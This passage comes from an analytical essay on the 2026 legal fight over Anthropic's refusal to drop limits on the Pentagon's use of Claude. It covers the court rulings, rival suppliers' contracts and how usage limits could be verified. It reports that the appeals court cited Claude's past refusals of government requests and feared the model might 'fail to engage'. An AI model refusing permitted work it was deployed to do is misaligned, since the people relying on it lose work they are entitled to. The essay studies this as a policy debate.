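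On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it. Amodei refused. He had already offered to help with an orderly handover to another supplier.

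On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

### Why two courts ruled differently

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, and the wording of the laws explains much of the difference between the results.

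| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
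| Does the motive have to be bad? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Lin found that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms did not make it a potential saboteur. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum assumed that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after delivery, a claim the government later abandoned. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Lin also found it telling that Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the department finalised the designation, saying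 the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her order lifted the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

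In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority read "manipulate" as not requiring bad intent. On that reading, Anthropic had manipulated how Claude worked by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions were, in Katsas's word, "noble". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

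Failure to engage is a serious danger, especially for a ship under missile attack. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer responded that the government can choose not to buy Claude if it does not meet the government's needs. But ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military. The court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

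Henderson thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that under the majority's broader reading, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying might count as a supply-chain risk. The government could reply that the Secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are unavailable. Those requirements protect ordinary suppliers only if courts examine the findings closely, and this court accepted convenience as a reason for a complete ban. Henderson's reading seems better because it lets the government reject a product without treating every unwelcome safeguard as a threat.

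The courts applied different laws, but that doesn't explain why they disagreed about retaliation. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept working with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. Lin was also judging Trump's order and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which are much harder to explain as a dispute about contract terms.

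Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could be applied to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under § 4713 stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

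### What other suppliers accepted

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement for use of its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

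This is a weaker limit than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. A weapon that satisfied the directive would presumably satisfy the clause. OpenAI said it had fixed the contract to the rules as they stood, so that the department couldn't loosen the clause later by changing its policy. That would not make the existing directive stricter.

OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards gave more protection than contract wording alone. Its models would run only in data centres, behind its own safety software, and employees with security clearance would stay involved. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, so this arrangement rules out one kind of autonomous weapon. It would not by itself rule out an autonomous gun that guards the road to a camp and is connected to the data centre by a buried cable.

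Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" in February. According to press reports in April, Google also agreed to allow use for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly includes wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. The full contracts are secret, so any comparison relies on leaks and on excerpts the companies chose to publish.

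The replacement argument counts against Anthropic only if the company's presence would have made the military's use of AI much safer. Hegseth did tell Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, but if it had accepted "all lawful uses", it would have had little power to make that use safer. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Their employers signed with the Pentagon anyway, but if enough of a company's engineers refuse, the next supplier may be harder to find.

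### Who should decide?

Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how their countries use force. They can be voted out, and they usually know more about a threat than a software company does. Military planning would also become very difficult if every supplier could veto operations. If 20 companies supplied parts of a weapon and each independently blocked 1% of its missions, together they would block about 18%.

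Suppliers have good reason to refuse work they judge unsafe. They often know best how their products fail, and under the ACM code, not building a system can be the best choice. A government's authority over its army does not give it a general right to any company's labour. The US government can use the Defense Production Act to override a supplier's wishes, but it should need a stronger reason than disliking a contract term.

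These claims are easier to reconcile than either side's rhetoric suggested. A supplier can state its limits before the sale, and the government can decide whether to buy on those terms. Lin noted that everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The claims conflict if the supplier changes the product after delivery, or if the government goes beyond refusing to buy and punishes the supplier.

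A company that sells the army a gun with no automatic mode, and makes that clear, takes no decision away from the army. But if a company switches off guns already in use because it dislikes the war, it may get the sentries killed, and it is making a decision that belongs to the government.

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to legislators and courts, which sounds like a fair compromise. There is a large body of American law on surveillance but much less on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wrote the main policy on those weapons itself. A supplier therefore has more reason to want its own contract term for autonomous weapons than for surveillance.

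However, Anthropic's limit could be clearer. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover a gun that selects people as targets, but it might also cover a ship's last-ditch defence against missiles, where waiting for a person to decide is often worse. A supplier could address part of Katsas's worry, and still keep the most important limit, by forbidding guns that select people and permitting missile defence under supervision.

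MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials who fear that the D.C. Circuit's ruling will discourage companies from adopting safeguards. The effect could be worst for technical safeguards, because the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its contract through training. A company that writes a limit into the contract but builds nothing to support it would be less exposed to that reasoning, but also less able to protect anyone.

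### What can a supplier verify on a classified network?

Anthropic could not technologically enforce its two contractual limits after deployment and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, according to Lin's August opinion as summarised in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026). Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no way to control military use once Claude was in place, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

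The D.C. Circuit put more weight on what happens before deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court cited Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The court also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, though Anthropic had later resolved them. A supplier can thus influence what a model tends to refuse without knowing what users ask it.

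Logs could help if an inspector with the right clearance could read them. If a share *v* of requests breaks the contract and the inspector reads *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k*. With one violation in every 1,000 requests, reading 500 gives about a 39% chance and reading 3,000 gives about 95%. These figures assume that the army logs every request and that the inspector recognises a violation.

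A breach of such conditions may be hard to recognise. A request to find armoured cars in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or directly to a weapon. An inspector would have to examine the weapon as well as the logs to see where the answer goes.

Company employees with security clearance might see this, but secrecy rules could prevent them from telling managers who lack clearance. They also work for a company that wants to keep its customer. A government inspector who does not answer to the weapon's commander would be more independent of both the company and the army. The contract could allow the inspector to tell the company whether the army is keeping each condition, so that the company could end the contract if it is not. The inspector would not reveal any operation, so the company would not learn enough to interfere with a mission.

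Some limits don't need this kind of continuing inspection. If the road guard's maker leaves out the connection between the computer and the trigger, the army would have to add hardware to create an automatic mode, and would know that it was breaking the agreement. The missing connection also can't surprise a soldier in battle, because the gun behaves the same way in tests. A language model that refuses some requests is less predictable, so its supplier should show the customer beforehand what it refuses and how often it refuses by mistake.

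### Answers to the code and humanitarian questions

| Question | Limits in a contract | Limits built into the product |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm justified and minimised? | Only for the uses the contract covers, and only if the army complies | Often better, unless the limit blocks a lawful defence at the wrong moment |
| Have designers tested and disclosed the limits? | The supplier should disclose the errors that led to each condition | Tests must cover mistaken refusals and attempts to remove the limit |
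| Do foreign civilians count fully? | Depends on the wording | Yes, if the limit works the same way everywhere |
| Can engineers object and be heard? | They can cite a written condition, but need to learn when the army breaks it | They can cite a failed test, though managers may fear losing the customer |
| Can someone foresee and limit the effects? | Poorly, if nobody outside the army sees the use | Fairly well, if nobody changes the product after testing |
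| Does an identifiable person judge and answer for it? | The commander, while the supplier answers for what it knew when it sold the product | The same, and the supplier also answers for how the limit behaves |
| Does it avoid selecting people by sensor alone? | Only if the contract forbids it and someone checks | Yes, while the weapon cannot fire without a person who examines the target |

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so the military could have put a foreign village under the same surveillance without breaching the terms. The limit on autonomous weapons did more to protect people abroad, since they are the most likely victims of such weapons.

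For the road guard, a company could leave out automatic fire, tell the army so before the sale, and promise not to change any gun in service without the army's consent. In return, the army would let an inspector check once a year that a soldier still has to fire each burst. If the army refused, it could buy a gun from another company, and the engineers could decide whether to go and work there.
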